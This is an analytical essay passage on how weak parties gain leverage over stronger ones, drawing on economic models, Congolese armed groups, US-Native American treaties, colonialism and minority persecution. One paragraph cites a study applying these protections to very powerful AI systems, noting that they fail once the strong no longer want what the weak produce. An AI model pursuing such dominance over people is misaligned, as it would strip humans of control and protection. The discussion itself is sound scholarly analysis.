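A boycott does not protect merchants from a ruler who can take their goods without asking. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak. This model is the hardest case for Barnett's argument about efficiency, because the taking wastes nothing.

### An efficient jungle

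In the jungle, a single ranking orders everyone by strength, and everyone knows it. A stronger person can take anything that a weaker one holds. The weaker person sees no point in resisting, so the stronger one loses nothing by taking it. Nobody can form alliances, and each person can consume only a limited amount. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that lies unclaimed or belongs to someone weaker.

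The equilibrium is the allocation that results when people choose in order of strength, each from what is left. If ten people each want one of ten houses, the strongest gets his favourite, the second strongest gets her favourite of the other nine, and so on until the weakest gets the last house.

If each person has a single favourite among the things he can choose, this outcome is efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

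1. The strongest person already has his favourite, so he must keep exactly what he has.
2. The second strongest already has her favourite among the rest, so she must keep what she has too.
3. The same goes for everyone below them, so the new division is the same as the old one.

Suppose three people have 100 sacks of grain among them and each can eat up to 60 a year. The strongest gets 60, the next gets 40, and the weakest gets none and starves. This is still Pareto efficient, because any grain for her would have to come from someone who wants it. If each of them could eat only 30 sacks, all three would have enough and 10 sacks would remain. So the weak depend entirely on the strong having limited wants. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that the desire for wealth may have no limit. In that case the strongest would get all 100 sacks, and this would be efficient too.

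Rubinstein means the model partly as a comment on how economists teach. Students learn that markets are efficient and tend to hear this as a recommendation, but the jungle is efficient too. In one example, a chief owns every house and wants only gold, while the merchants own gold and want only houses. The richest merchant gets his first choice of house in a market, and the strongest gets it in the jungle. Whether either result is acceptable depends on how people got their gold or their strength.

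Barnett's argument works only if war destroys something. In the jungle the weak give way and nobody fights, so a compromise would prevent no losses. In Fearon's notation, A's chance of winning, p, is 1, and the losses from fighting, a and b, are both zero. If A's wants are unlimited, A will accept only the whole prize.

The jungle is not always efficient, though, which leaves some room for trade. Say there are two men, 60 sacks of wheat and 60 of rye. The stronger man wants 60 sacks and does not mind which grain he gets, but the weaker one cannot digest rye. If the stronger man happens to take the wheat, the weaker one starves, although a swap would save him and leave the stronger man no worse off. In his own closing comments, Piccione suggests that such waste is more common once people produce things, because a strong man may choose the production method that suits him without considering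 what it leaves for others.

Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, study a stronger party who can take some things by force and then trade. The two parties do trade, but the seizure shapes the terms because it fixes the weaker party's disagreement point, which is what that party is left with if bargaining fails. The stronger party can therefore use what he took as a threat. If he took the wheat, for example, he could sell it back for a year's labour.

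### Hume and Hart on equality

David Hume thought that the strong would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, he wrote, but they could own nothing without our permission, and "our compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on what we did. Hume believed that animals are in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves just as superior to Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity in their treatment of them.

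In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed a few facts about people that give them reason to have law. One is that they are approximately equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep, so a system of mutual forbearance and compromise makes sense for everyone. States differ far more in strength than people do, and Hart thought this was one reason international law has never worked well as a system of organised sanctions.

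Hart's point is about individuals, and a group can post a guard while its members sleep. Hume's creatures are helpless in every respect, but most weak parties have some leverage, meaning something they can withhold from the strong or a cost they can impose. It can come from:

- **Resistance.** They can make it expensive to rob them. This works less well as fighting becomes more decisive, and hardly at all if the strong expect to lose almost nothing.
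- **Future output.** They will produce less next year if the strong take everything now.
- **Refusal to produce.** They can keep nothing in store that is worth stealing.
- **Exit.** They can move to another ruler.
- **Allies.** Someone stronger may have reasons of his own to protect them.

### Bandits who stay

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argues that a ruler has reason to limit what he takes if he values his subjects' future output. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on, while a stationary bandit controls the territory and steals from the same people every year through taxes. The stationary bandit leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and drives off other robbers, because he collects more when they produce more. Olson calls this an encompassing interest. One of his examples is the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang,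 who taxed his subjects heavily but fought the roving bandits, which most of his subjects apparently thought a good exchange.

Take a village that produces 160(1 − t) sacks a year when the ruler's tax rate is t. His revenue is 160t(1 − t), which is largest at t = ½. The village then produces 80 sacks and he collects 40. He could instead seize all 80, along with seed and livestock worth another 20, but from then on he could get only 10 sacks a year out of the village. Call the loot S, the yearly tax T and the yearly yield after looting s. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is worth T / (1 − δ) today and looting is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The ruler does at least as well by taxing if

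T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

This is the merchants' condition for honest trade again, with loot in place of the gain from cheating, and it simplifies in the same way to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With these figures the threshold is 60/90, or 0.67. Other circumstances would require more patience or less:

| The ruler's situation | S | T | s | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village as described | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
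| The village has more to steal | 200 | 40 | 10 | 0.84 |
| He can bring in other workers after looting | 100 | 40 | 35 | 0.92 |
| Other workers would do just as well | 100 | 40 | 40 | 1, which nobody has |
| Villagers keep working under a heavier tax | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.33 |

A village is safest from looting when its ruler can take a lot from it every year. It loses this protection if the ruler can replace the villagers.

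To prefer taxing the village to looting it, the ruler must also expect to keep it. Suppose he will still control it next year with probability q, and gets nothing more from it if he loses it. His effective discount factor is then δq. If δ is 0.9, he taxes only if q is at least 0.74, so he will loot the village now if he sees more than about a one-in-four chance of losing it each year.

Under a secure ruler, the villagers keep 40 sacks, which is far more than a looter would leave them but only a quarter of the 160 they would have if nobody robbed them. The ruler also spends too little on improvements. A dyke that adds 10 sacks a year brings him only 5 in tax, so he will not spend more than 5 a year on it, even though he and the village together would gain from one that cost 9.

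### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s the Congolese government has lost control of large areas in the east of the country, and many armed groups have set themselves up there as rulers. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes one that had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. The group took a census to collect a monthly poll tax, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own logo and anthem.

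No state had kept the records Sánchez de la Sierra needed to find out when bandits settle, so his surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. They interviewed households privately, then worked with elders and people who knew the mining business to reconstruct the history of the villages and 411 mining sites for each year from 1995 to 2013. He then examined how armed groups responded when world mineral prices changed for reasons unconnected with the villages. In 2000 the coming release of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a scramble for coltan, an ore used in electronics. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram and collapsed at the end of the year. Gold became much more expensive after 2006.

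A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, too much to hide, while a gold miner finds a few grams. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of the mines, taxed the ore on its way out and protected the people who dug it. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where the miners' families spent the money. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of control, taxation and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index for the villages by 0.33. The effect of coltan was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly it out.

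This supports Olson's view that bandits settle where there is something to tax. But these bandits arrived violently. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

It is less clear that the residents gained. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by purchases of cattle, weddings and arrivals of migrants, and compared villages under a stationary bandit with villages that had none:

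| Who ruled the village | Share of all episodes | Episodes in which households saw the ruler as legitimate | Change in welfare, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 0.24 for both militias together |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 0.24 for both militias together |
| Army units running their own rackets | 26% | 69% | 0.32 |
| Groups tied to foreign interests | 37% | 17% | none he could detect |

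Bandits may have chosen villages that were about to prosper anyway, so he also used the 2003 peace agreement, which made many groups leave. By this estimate, militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, and rule by the main foreign-backed group again made no measurable difference. These figures rely on memories of events up to twenty years old, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.71 is a reason not to take either too literally.

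Under Olson's theory, villagers need not gain, since a ruler can tax away everything his protection adds. Sánchez de la Sierra thinks residents gained where the ruler's mission included their well-being, which would mean that the compassion Hume described partly explains the gains. But the militia result came mostly from regional militias, which few households thought legitimate. Village militias were closer to the people but perhaps too weak to protect them.

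*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses the same data to test directly whether a long horizon restrains a bandit, which the evidence above does not test. Until 2009 a Rwandan armed group with a reputation for brutality ruled 18 of the villages, almost all in a single chiefdom. It taxed them all, ran courts in nearly all, and seldom attacked them. Then about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest. It could no longer hold the villages long enough to tax them, but it could still raid them at night for half an hour or so.

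By 2011 the group taxed only a tenth of these villages. Its chance of pillaging one in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, from a base of 9 per cent, while its raids on other villages did not increase. A member of an armed group explained that fighters who know they will lose a village take what they can, because "there is nothing to save". Henn and colleagues considered whether the group instead wanted revenge on villagers who had helped the army, but attacks that residents understood as punishment rose by only 4 points, which could be chance. The evidence comes from one military campaign in one small area, but it is what the patience condition predicts, and the group had little affection for the people it taxed.

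The government had meant to free these villages but exposed them to something worse. Henn and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, the published version of the study, that where the government negotiated with rebels instead, the rebels did not turn to plunder. But the negotiations reduced the state's legitimacy and prompted new rebel groups to form.

### Selling to robbers on credit

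Even raiders who don't want to govern depend on other people to produce something worth taking. In *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson describes how people in the interior of west central Africa took advantage of this in the late precolonial period. Armed traders came from the coast for goods such as ivory and rubber, and they were strong enough to take what they found. The producers responded by keeping little that was worth taking. The traders could then either go home with almost nothing or pay in advance for goods that had not yet been produced.

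Suppose a trader finds goods worth 10 in a village. He can steal them, or he can leave cloth that cost him 40 and collect ivory worth 100 next year. Credit is the better choice if

100δ − 40 ≥ 10,

which means that δ is at least one half. He needs to look only one season ahead, unlike the bandit who forgoes loot for the sake of many years of taxes. When he returns, he finds the ivory that the villagers owe him and little else, so there is nothing more to steal. If they have not collected it, he can punish them. His superior force made ordinary trade impossible, but now it secures the debt. He also has some reason to protect the villagers from other raiders, since dead debtors do not pay.

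The villagers gain if they value the cloth more than the labour of getting the ivory, and they can hold out for good terms only if they can live without the trader. The method also fails for anything that people cannot refuse to produce. Land and standing forest are there whether or not anyone works, and a raider can carry people off and force them to work elsewhere. This was a real danger in west central Africa, which had supplied the Atlantic slave trade for centuries.

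Hiding output is a weaker form of the same leverage, because the strong can tax something else. Congolese gold miners could conceal what they found, so armed groups could not easily tax it. Sánchez de la Sierra found that the groups instead charged people for permission to work at the mines and taxed the village food markets.

### Somewhere else to go

People who can leave depend less on a ruler's patience. If a neighbouring ruler would take 15 sacks a year from a farmer, and moving would cost the farmer the equivalent of 5 sacks a year, his current ruler can take at most 20 before he leaves. An armed group with its own census and anthem charged businesses a tenth of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state. The counts of Champagne also had reason to protect merchants who could take their business elsewhere.

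Exit is worth little to a farmer whose wealth is all in his land. It also disappears if rulers agree to send runaways back, or if one of them conquers the rest. Rivalry between rulers can also hurt the people they compete for. A ruler lowers the tax when he fears that villagers will move to his rival, but if he fears that the rival will seize the village, he has less reason to protect its future revenue and may loot it first.

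Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies exit, encompassing interest and credit to very powerful AI systems, and finds that the weaker side does best under exit, worse under encompassing interest and worst under credit. All three stop protecting the weak if the strong no longer want what the weak produce. A ruler who can get cheaper workers elsewhere has no reason to protect the villagers' harvest, pay them in advance or object if they leave.

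### Protectors who collect tribute

The remaining hope for a weak party is a stronger one with an interest in keeping others away from it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined how such protection might arise from extortion. In Axelrod (1995), *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, ten simulated actors stand in a circle and follow simple rules:

1. Each starts with wealth of between 300 and 500 and gains 20 a year.
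2. Every year the program picks three actors at random. Each may demand a tribute of 250 from a weaker actor, at first only from a neighbour.
3. The target pays or fights. In a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth.
4. Two actors become more committed to each other when one pays the other tribute or when they fight on the same side. They become less committed when they fight on opposite sides.
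5. Others can join a fight on the side to which they are more committed. The greater their commitment, the more of their wealth they contribute.

If an actor with wealth of 400 demands tribute from one with 300, a fight costs the target 100 and the attacker 75. The target fights, because paying would cost it 250. Once the attacker and its supporters together have more than 1,000, a target that would have to fight alone loses less by paying the tribute. Each payment strengthens the tie between the target and the attacker, which brings more actors within reach of the next demand.

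Lasting blocs formed in this way. In one run the ten actors had divided into two blocs by year 50, and nobody fought after year 200. Across the runs, the strongest member of a bloc defended the weaker ones against outsiders, and no member ever fought it. Axelrod had not written either result into the rules, but he had assumed that tribute creates loyalty on both sides. That assumption has some basis, because an actor without commitments did very badly, but a protector that felt no loyalty to its clients might behave differently.

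The simulation gives Barnett some support, since a kind of order emerged among unequal actors that began by threatening each other. No general rule bound the strongest actor, so this order was not law. Its clients were safe from everyone else, but it kept demanding tribute from them. It chose the most profitable target each time, which usually kept any of them from becoming strong.

An early advantage did not guarantee success. Of the 50 actors in five runs, 14 ended with more than 10,000, and half of these had started with less than the average. But no actor began with even twice the wealth of another, so the runs are weak evidence of what happens when one party is overwhelmingly strong from the start.

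Protection can also ruin the protector. Late in one run, weaker members of the richest actor's bloc drew it into a series of wars that destroyed more than three quarters of all the wealth in the simulation. Axelrod compares this to the overextended commitments of the Habsburgs and the British Empire. A protector that foresaw such losses would have good reason to stop protecting weaker members.

In this model, an actor can attack a distant target only if everyone in between joins it. When Axelrod removed this limit and let every actor reach every other, as a navy can, a single powerful actor tended to dominate. The weak then have no second power to turn to, just as nobody can deter the most powerful agent in *The Emergence of Enforcement*.

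A rival power can help the weak even if it has no bargain with them. In Medellín, Colombia, boundary changes in 1987 left some city blocks closer to the state's security forces than others for three decades. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues found that gangs closer to the state came to govern more, mainly in neighbourhoods where the drug trade could be most profitable. Gang leaders told the researchers that they governed to protect their drug income from the police, since an orderly and loyal neighbourhood means fewer seizures and arrests. The residents' leverage is their loyalty, which the gangs would value much less if the police withdrew or the drug trade moved elsewhere.

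## How unequal groups have treated one another

Barnett implied that groups under a shared legal order treat each other better than groups without one when he set colonial conquest aside as a clash between separate legal systems. We can roughly check this against historical cases. European settlers and Native American nations had no common ruler or court when they met. In contrast, Christians and Jews in German cities, or Hindus and Muslims in Indian ports, usually lived under the same ruler, and the minority often had no soldiers of its own.

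### Treaties and battles in North America

For its first fifty years the United States mostly acquired Native American land by treaty. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why this changed, since both sides should have preferred a settlement to a fight. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which repeats a newspaper summary of their work, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. After the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. A short account of *Raid or Trade?* by the International Center for Law & Economics puts the turning point earlier, at about 1830.

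Anderson and McChesney argue that settlers had less reason to seek peace once others paid for the fighting. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call out the local militia, so they looked for peaceful solutions. The United States then built up a standing army for the Mexican War of the 1840s and a much larger one for the Civil War. Settlers could now send for soldiers paid by taxpayers all over the country.

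Suppose 1,000 settlers in a country of 100,000 people want land worth $100,000 to them. Its owners would sell for $40,000, and taking it by force would cost $150,000. If the settlers pay for the purchase or the war themselves, they gain $60,000 by buying and lose $50,000 by fighting. If every inhabitant pays an equal share of the war, the settlers pay only $1,500 and gain $98,500. The other 99,000 people lose $1.50 each, hardly enough to make them organise against the war. Fearon's proof that a bargain better than war always exists doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each side is a single decision-maker who bears its own losses.

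Anderson and McChesney argue that a standing army creates a class of professionals who gain from war even when the population as a whole loses. The American Conservative quotes General Sherman complaining in 1866 that he did not see how the army could find a decent excuse for an Indian war.

The estimated effects are large. FEE's *Why the Founding Fathers Feared a Standing Army* (2019), an essay from a libertarian publisher, reports that Anderson and McChesney attributed almost 12 additional battles a year to the army of the Mexican War and around 25 a year to the Civil War build-up. Their estimates allow for population growth and newly settled land, but they rest on only two build-ups in a century, and other things changed at the same time. The frontier reached the Plains, where people followed the bison and land ownership was harder to establish, which made land harder to buy.

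In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) mapped 101 major battles, but they warn that such lists vastly understate the violence, which included bounties for scalps in California, Minnesota and Arizona. When soldiers replace settlers and militias, battle counts may begin to include some violence that previously wasn't recorded as a battle.

Another problem with the cost argument is that the federal government also paid for the land it acquired by treaty, about $800 million by the twentieth century according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. If taxpayers in the example had paid for the purchase as well as the war, the settlers would have gained $99,600 by buying and $98,500 by fighting, so they would still have preferred to buy. A public army therefore matters most when the owners refuse to sell, or when the government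 has already paid for the soldiers and another battle adds little expense.

### When those who decide also pay

Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the model for colonial North America. Raiding can go ahead even when it loses money overall, if a small group collects most of the gains and spreads the costs over everyone else. In 1665, when Quebec had 3,215 colonists, the French crown sent a regiment of 1,200 men, which campaigned against the Mohawks. Taxpayers across the French empire paid for the regiment, and the colonists benefited. Fighting at their own expense would have been costly for the colonists, because a musket could cost them about a third of a year's income.

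Candela and Geloso's main case is an exception to the general pattern. French colonists known as the Acadians settled around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, and lived beside the Mi'kmaq in peace for more than a century. The French and British governments took turns claiming the region and did little to govern or defend it. Both peoples made decisions by consensus, the Acadians in parish assemblies and the Mi'kmaq in a council of chiefs, and neither could force anyone to fight or pay for a war. Candela and Geloso estimate that the Acadians were richer than the colonists in Quebec and about as well off as New Englanders.

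The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq came to trade and live in peace with separate laws and no common government, which is the opposite of what Barnett's reply would lead one to expect. But the Acadians were few and mostly farmed tidal marshes they had drained themselves, so they may have taken less from the Mi'kmaq than other colonists took from their neighbours. The two peoples were also much more evenly matched than the United States and the tribes it later fought. Their long peace did not protect the Acadians from a third party with an army and a navy, and British forces deported most of them in 1755.

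An army need not lead to more raiding if the people who pay for it also decide when to use it. Between 1776 and 1867, Britain managed relations with the native peoples of Canada and paid for the troops. Conflicts there were fewer and less intense than in the United States, and violence increased after Canada began to govern itself. Candela and Geloso suggest that rule from London may have restrained the settlers, but they leave the question to later research.

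### More treaties, worse terms

In the 1790s the United States had good reasons to negotiate with Native American nations. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that the nations would side with a European power. Several of them, including the Haudenosaunee, the Cherokee and the Shawnee, had formed an alliance by 1786. According to Carlos and colleagues, the federal government had concluded by 1790 that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that if settlements by a few intruders on Indian land led to war, they would cost the other inhabitants "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought sending soldiers against the intruders would be more just and less expensive.

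This is Barnett's argument about efficiency, and for a time the stronger side's leaders believed it. But Jefferson's reasoning depended on the cost of war, which fell as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. The two sides continued to make treaties, but on different terms.

For *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) collected about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 and compared their language by computer. He used well-known examples to place the agreements on a scale from mild to harsh, according to what they demanded of the tribes. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties and gave the House of Representatives more say, but this made little difference. Spirling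 concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, its institutions hardly matter for the weaker side.

His scale measures the wording of agreements rather than what the tribes received. Wood (1992) looked at prices in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. Since 1790 a tribe could legally sell only to the federal government, so buyers could not bid against each other and push up the price as more settlers made the land more valuable.

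Settlers made it harder for tribes to keep their land. Carlos and colleagues divided the United States into its present counties and estimated how the chance that a tribe would cede land depended on the number of settlers at the start of each decade up to 1871. Even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely, however many settlers the county itself had.

Terms were already getting worse for the tribes in the 1820s, when treaties still outnumbered battles and the army of the Mexican War was two decades away, so the large number of treaties is weak evidence that compromise worked. In the earlier notation, p had moved in favour of the United States, and the range of possible bargains moved with it. Peace may have spared both sides the damage of a war, but the share left to the tribes kept shrinking. Many agreements were hardly bargains. According to a reference article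 from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the government often obtained consent by fraud or duress, as when the Lakota surrendered the Black Hills in 1877.

People who wanted something other than land got on better with the tribes. Between 1840 and 1860, large numbers of emigrants crossed the Plains by wagon to reach the Pacific coast. Native Americans killed only 362 of them, and white people killed 426 Native Americans, according to *Don’t Circle the Wagons* (2007), a book review in Christianity Today. Most organised attacks on wagon trains came later, as settlers used up more resources and the army attacked more often.

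Demand for land also helps to explain why some groups were able to stay. When officials urged the Native communities of Michigan to move west, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money from earlier treaties. Carlos and colleagues think the communities resisted successfully because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's. Those who bought land gained some protection under the settlers' laws, but they had to pay for land that had once been theirs.

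### Promises neither side could keep

A treaty protected a tribe only as long as the United States kept it. In the 1780s soldiers under General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more kept arriving. In 1807 Congress authorised military force against squatters. The government rarely used it, and as squatters gained votes, Congress began to give them the first right to buy the land they had occupied.

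Signing treaties did not protect Native land in California. In 1851, two years after the rush of miners, more than 100 Native nations signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million, roughly a ninth of their land. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost the rest of their land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained minerals and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders" once mining there became profitable.

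He was describing a commitment problem, made harder because even a government that meant to keep its word could not control its own citizens, or at least did not think it worth the trouble. When the government did sign and ratify a treaty, it often took more land later. Carlos and colleagues found counties where it had taken land through as many as five separate treaties, laws or presidential orders.

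Some Native American groups had a similar difficulty. The Navajo had no ruler who could bind all of them to an agreement, as the blog Unenumerated (2008) points out in a discussion of a history of the Southwest. Men whom American generals took for chiefs signed treaties that they could not enforce on other Navajo. The blog uses the resulting years of attacks and reprisals against economists who expect people without a government to bargain their way to an efficient outcome. (Even so, Navajo raiders took care to leave their neighbours enough breeding animals to rebuild the herds, like Olson's bandits who settle down.)

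Fearon and Laitin describe in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own members for wronging the other group. This would have helped on both sides, but in the United States only the offenders, and not their victims, could vote.

Barnett might answer that all this still happened between separate legal orders. But by the 1820s, the United States and the Cherokee had traded and made treaties for decades, and the Cherokee took their dispute with Georgia to the Supreme Court. These long dealings and access to the stronger side's courts did not stop the army from marching the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

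### Whether colonising Africa paid

Barnett also doubted that colonising Africa was very profitable for Europeans, and thought that modern trade would have served them better even selfishly. If so, better-informed rulers might still choose colonisation, because the people who promote a conquest can profit greatly from it even when it is a bad investment for their country.

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, 1986) examined the accounts of the British Empire as a whole and concluded that individual investors benefited economically but the British public did not. Taxpayers in Britain paid for much of the empire's defence, while the investors kept their returns. The settlers in the earlier example had the same advantage.

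The costs to the conqueror may also have been small. Élise Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculated that French West Africa took only 0.29 per cent of France's public spending, most of it for the military and central administration. France supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. Africans paid nearly all the rest in taxes, and a disproportionate share of the revenue went to French officials' salaries. Even a modest gain could therefore have made colonial rule in the region worthwhile for France.

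The Congo is an extreme case because one man took so much of the profit. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, without consulting the Congolese. He made a fortune from rubber, which his agents and the companies he licensed forced people to collect by taking hostages and killing those who resisted.

These cases do little to weaken Barnett's comparison with trade. Europe might well have earned more in the long run by buying from prosperous Africans than by ruling poor ones. But the investors and officials who gained from conquest had no reason to expect to gain from trade a century later. If colonisation really was unprofitable for Europe, it counts against his general claim more than a profitable conquest would, because powerful states colonised anyway.

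### How weak states survive

About half of the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear. The rivals are like Fearon's two gunslingers, since neither can trust the other to leave the buffer alone. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland among themselves in this way by 1795. A second great power nearby can therefore destroy a weak state as well as protect it.

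Since 1945 conquerors have very rarely eliminated a whole state. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored it within seven months. But the norm protects a state's existence more than its independence, because an invader can still replace the government without changing the borders.

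Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take part of a country remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. States used to start wars to occupy large territories, but now they more often seize a small area quickly, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and gamble that the victim will not go to war over it. Altman infers that states have become more reluctant to start wars, rather than more respectful of borders. His explanation is closer to Fearon's reasoning about the losses from war than to a legal order, and it suggests that thinly populated border areas are still at risk.

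Russia's treatment of Ukraine followed both patterns. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Moscow had kept the means of launching the weapons, so their value as a deterrent is uncertain. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with very little fighting. In February 2022 it invaded on a far larger scale, failed to take Kyiv, and in September declared that it had annexed four more regions, parts of which it did not control. Unlike the farmer, who wisely kept his wall, Ukraine had given up a possible defense in exchange for promises that nobody enforced. It kept its capital by fighting, with weapons from allies who had their own reasons to stop Russia.

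Communities that other governments do not recognise as states lack even this protection. In September 2023 Azerbaijan, the stronger party, took the Armenian-run enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh in an offensive of about a day. The enclave lay inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, so international law supported its claim to the territory. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the entire population, fled within about a week.

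### Minorities with something to offer

A minority that lives under the same ruler as the majority seldom has an army or a border to defend, but it may do work that the majority needs. Saumitra Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied whether such work protected Muslims in Indian towns. Medieval Muslim merchants had a large advantage in Indian Ocean trade, helped by the pilgrimage to Mecca, where Hindus could not go. Hindus in the ports gained from this trade and could not have taken it over by robbing the merchants, because it depended on overseas contacts that a mob could not seize.

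Jha collected records of riots and compared towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, even though their populations were more mixed, which might have made violence more likely. Between 1950 and 1995, they were half as prone as the other towns.

Europeans had broken Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade about two centuries before the first of these periods began, so the protection outlasted its original reason. Jha attributes this to local organisations and habits that had developed around trade between the two groups and kept giving people reasons to cooperate. This is some of the best evidence that a bargain between unequal groups can develop into something more durable. The protection may also have been weakening, since the ports' advantage was smaller after 1950, although much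 else changed in India at the same time.

German cities are a harsher test, because there the majority learned to do the minority's work. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, and Jews were more often literate, so many Jews became moneylenders. After 1517, regions that became Protestant relaxed the ban and taught more people to read. In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (2019), Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali followed more than 1,000 cities over six centuries and compared how the treatment of Jews changed in Protestant and Catholic areas.

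Becker and Pascali found that persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was greater in cities where Jews had already worked as moneylenders, as competition in moneylending would predict. Martin Luther's vicious writings against Jews are another possible explanation, but his preaching alone would not obviously produce that difference between cities. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a ruler who can bring in other workers needs far more patience to leave the villagers alone.

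The two studies do not quite contradict each other. Hindus and Muslims in the ports kept some institutions that made cooperation worthwhile after the ocean trade had gone. In Protestant Germany, Christians entered the same business as the minority in the same towns, so they gained from the minority's losses. Protection probably lasts longer when the majority does not profit directly from driving the minority out.

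Providing a service may become dangerous even when nobody else can provide it. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2020) studied pogroms (mob attacks on Jews) between 1800 and 1927 in the part of the Russian Empire where Jews could legally settle. Many Jews there lent money or traded grain. Pogroms broke out when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated lending and the grain trade. Harvest failures did not generally lead to pogroms, so resentment of Jews after a bad year cannot be the whole explanation.

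Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by repeated dealing. After a bad harvest in quiet times, a lender would postpone or forgive a debt because he expected to do business with the same peasant for years. Suppose a peasant owes 20 roubles now and offers to pay 30 next year. If q is the chance that he will pay, and the lender's discount factor is 0.9, waiting is worth 27q roubles to the lender, so he waits as long as q is at least 0.74. In a revolution, neither man can be sure that the debt will be honoured in a year, so the lender demands immediate payment from a peasant who has just lost his crop.

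Attackers also had more to gain from violence against moneylenders than against overseas traders. A mob that drove out Muslim merchants would have lost their overseas contacts, but peasants who killed or expelled a moneylender might never have to repay him. Moneylending protected Jews in ordinary years but made them targets in a crisis. Jews and their attackers lived under the same government and laws, and the violence came when that government was weakest. A shared legal order may therefore protect a minority only as long as people expect it to last.

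### Trade with many partners

States can replace their trading partners too. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) model a world in which trade benefits everyone, war interrupts it, and leaders are rational but cannot observe each other's willingness to fight. A dispute between two countries is less likely to turn into war if they trade a great deal with each other, but more likely if they trade a great deal with the rest of the world.

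A country with many trading partners is like the wool merchant once he could earn nearly as much elsewhere. If it gains 10 a year from trade with its neighbour, and trade with other countries could replace 8 of that, a war with the neighbour would reduce its gains from trade by only 2 a year, so it can risk demanding more.

Martin and colleagues tested the prediction on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found both effects. The direction of causation is hard to establish, because countries also trade less with neighbours they expect to fight. The researchers tried several ways to account for this and still found both effects.

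For a weak country, the important question is how much the strong one would lose if trade between them stopped. A large economy with a hundred partners may lose almost no trade by fighting a small neighbour, while the neighbour may depend on it for nearly everything. Barnett's expectation that trade will support peace is most plausible when the weaker side supplies something hard to get elsewhere.

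### Groups that left few records

All this evidence comes from recorded cases, so two kinds of outcome are easy to miss. Neighbours who live together quietly may go unrecorded because they sign few treaties and fight no battles, and peoples who disappear leave nobody to tell what happened to them.

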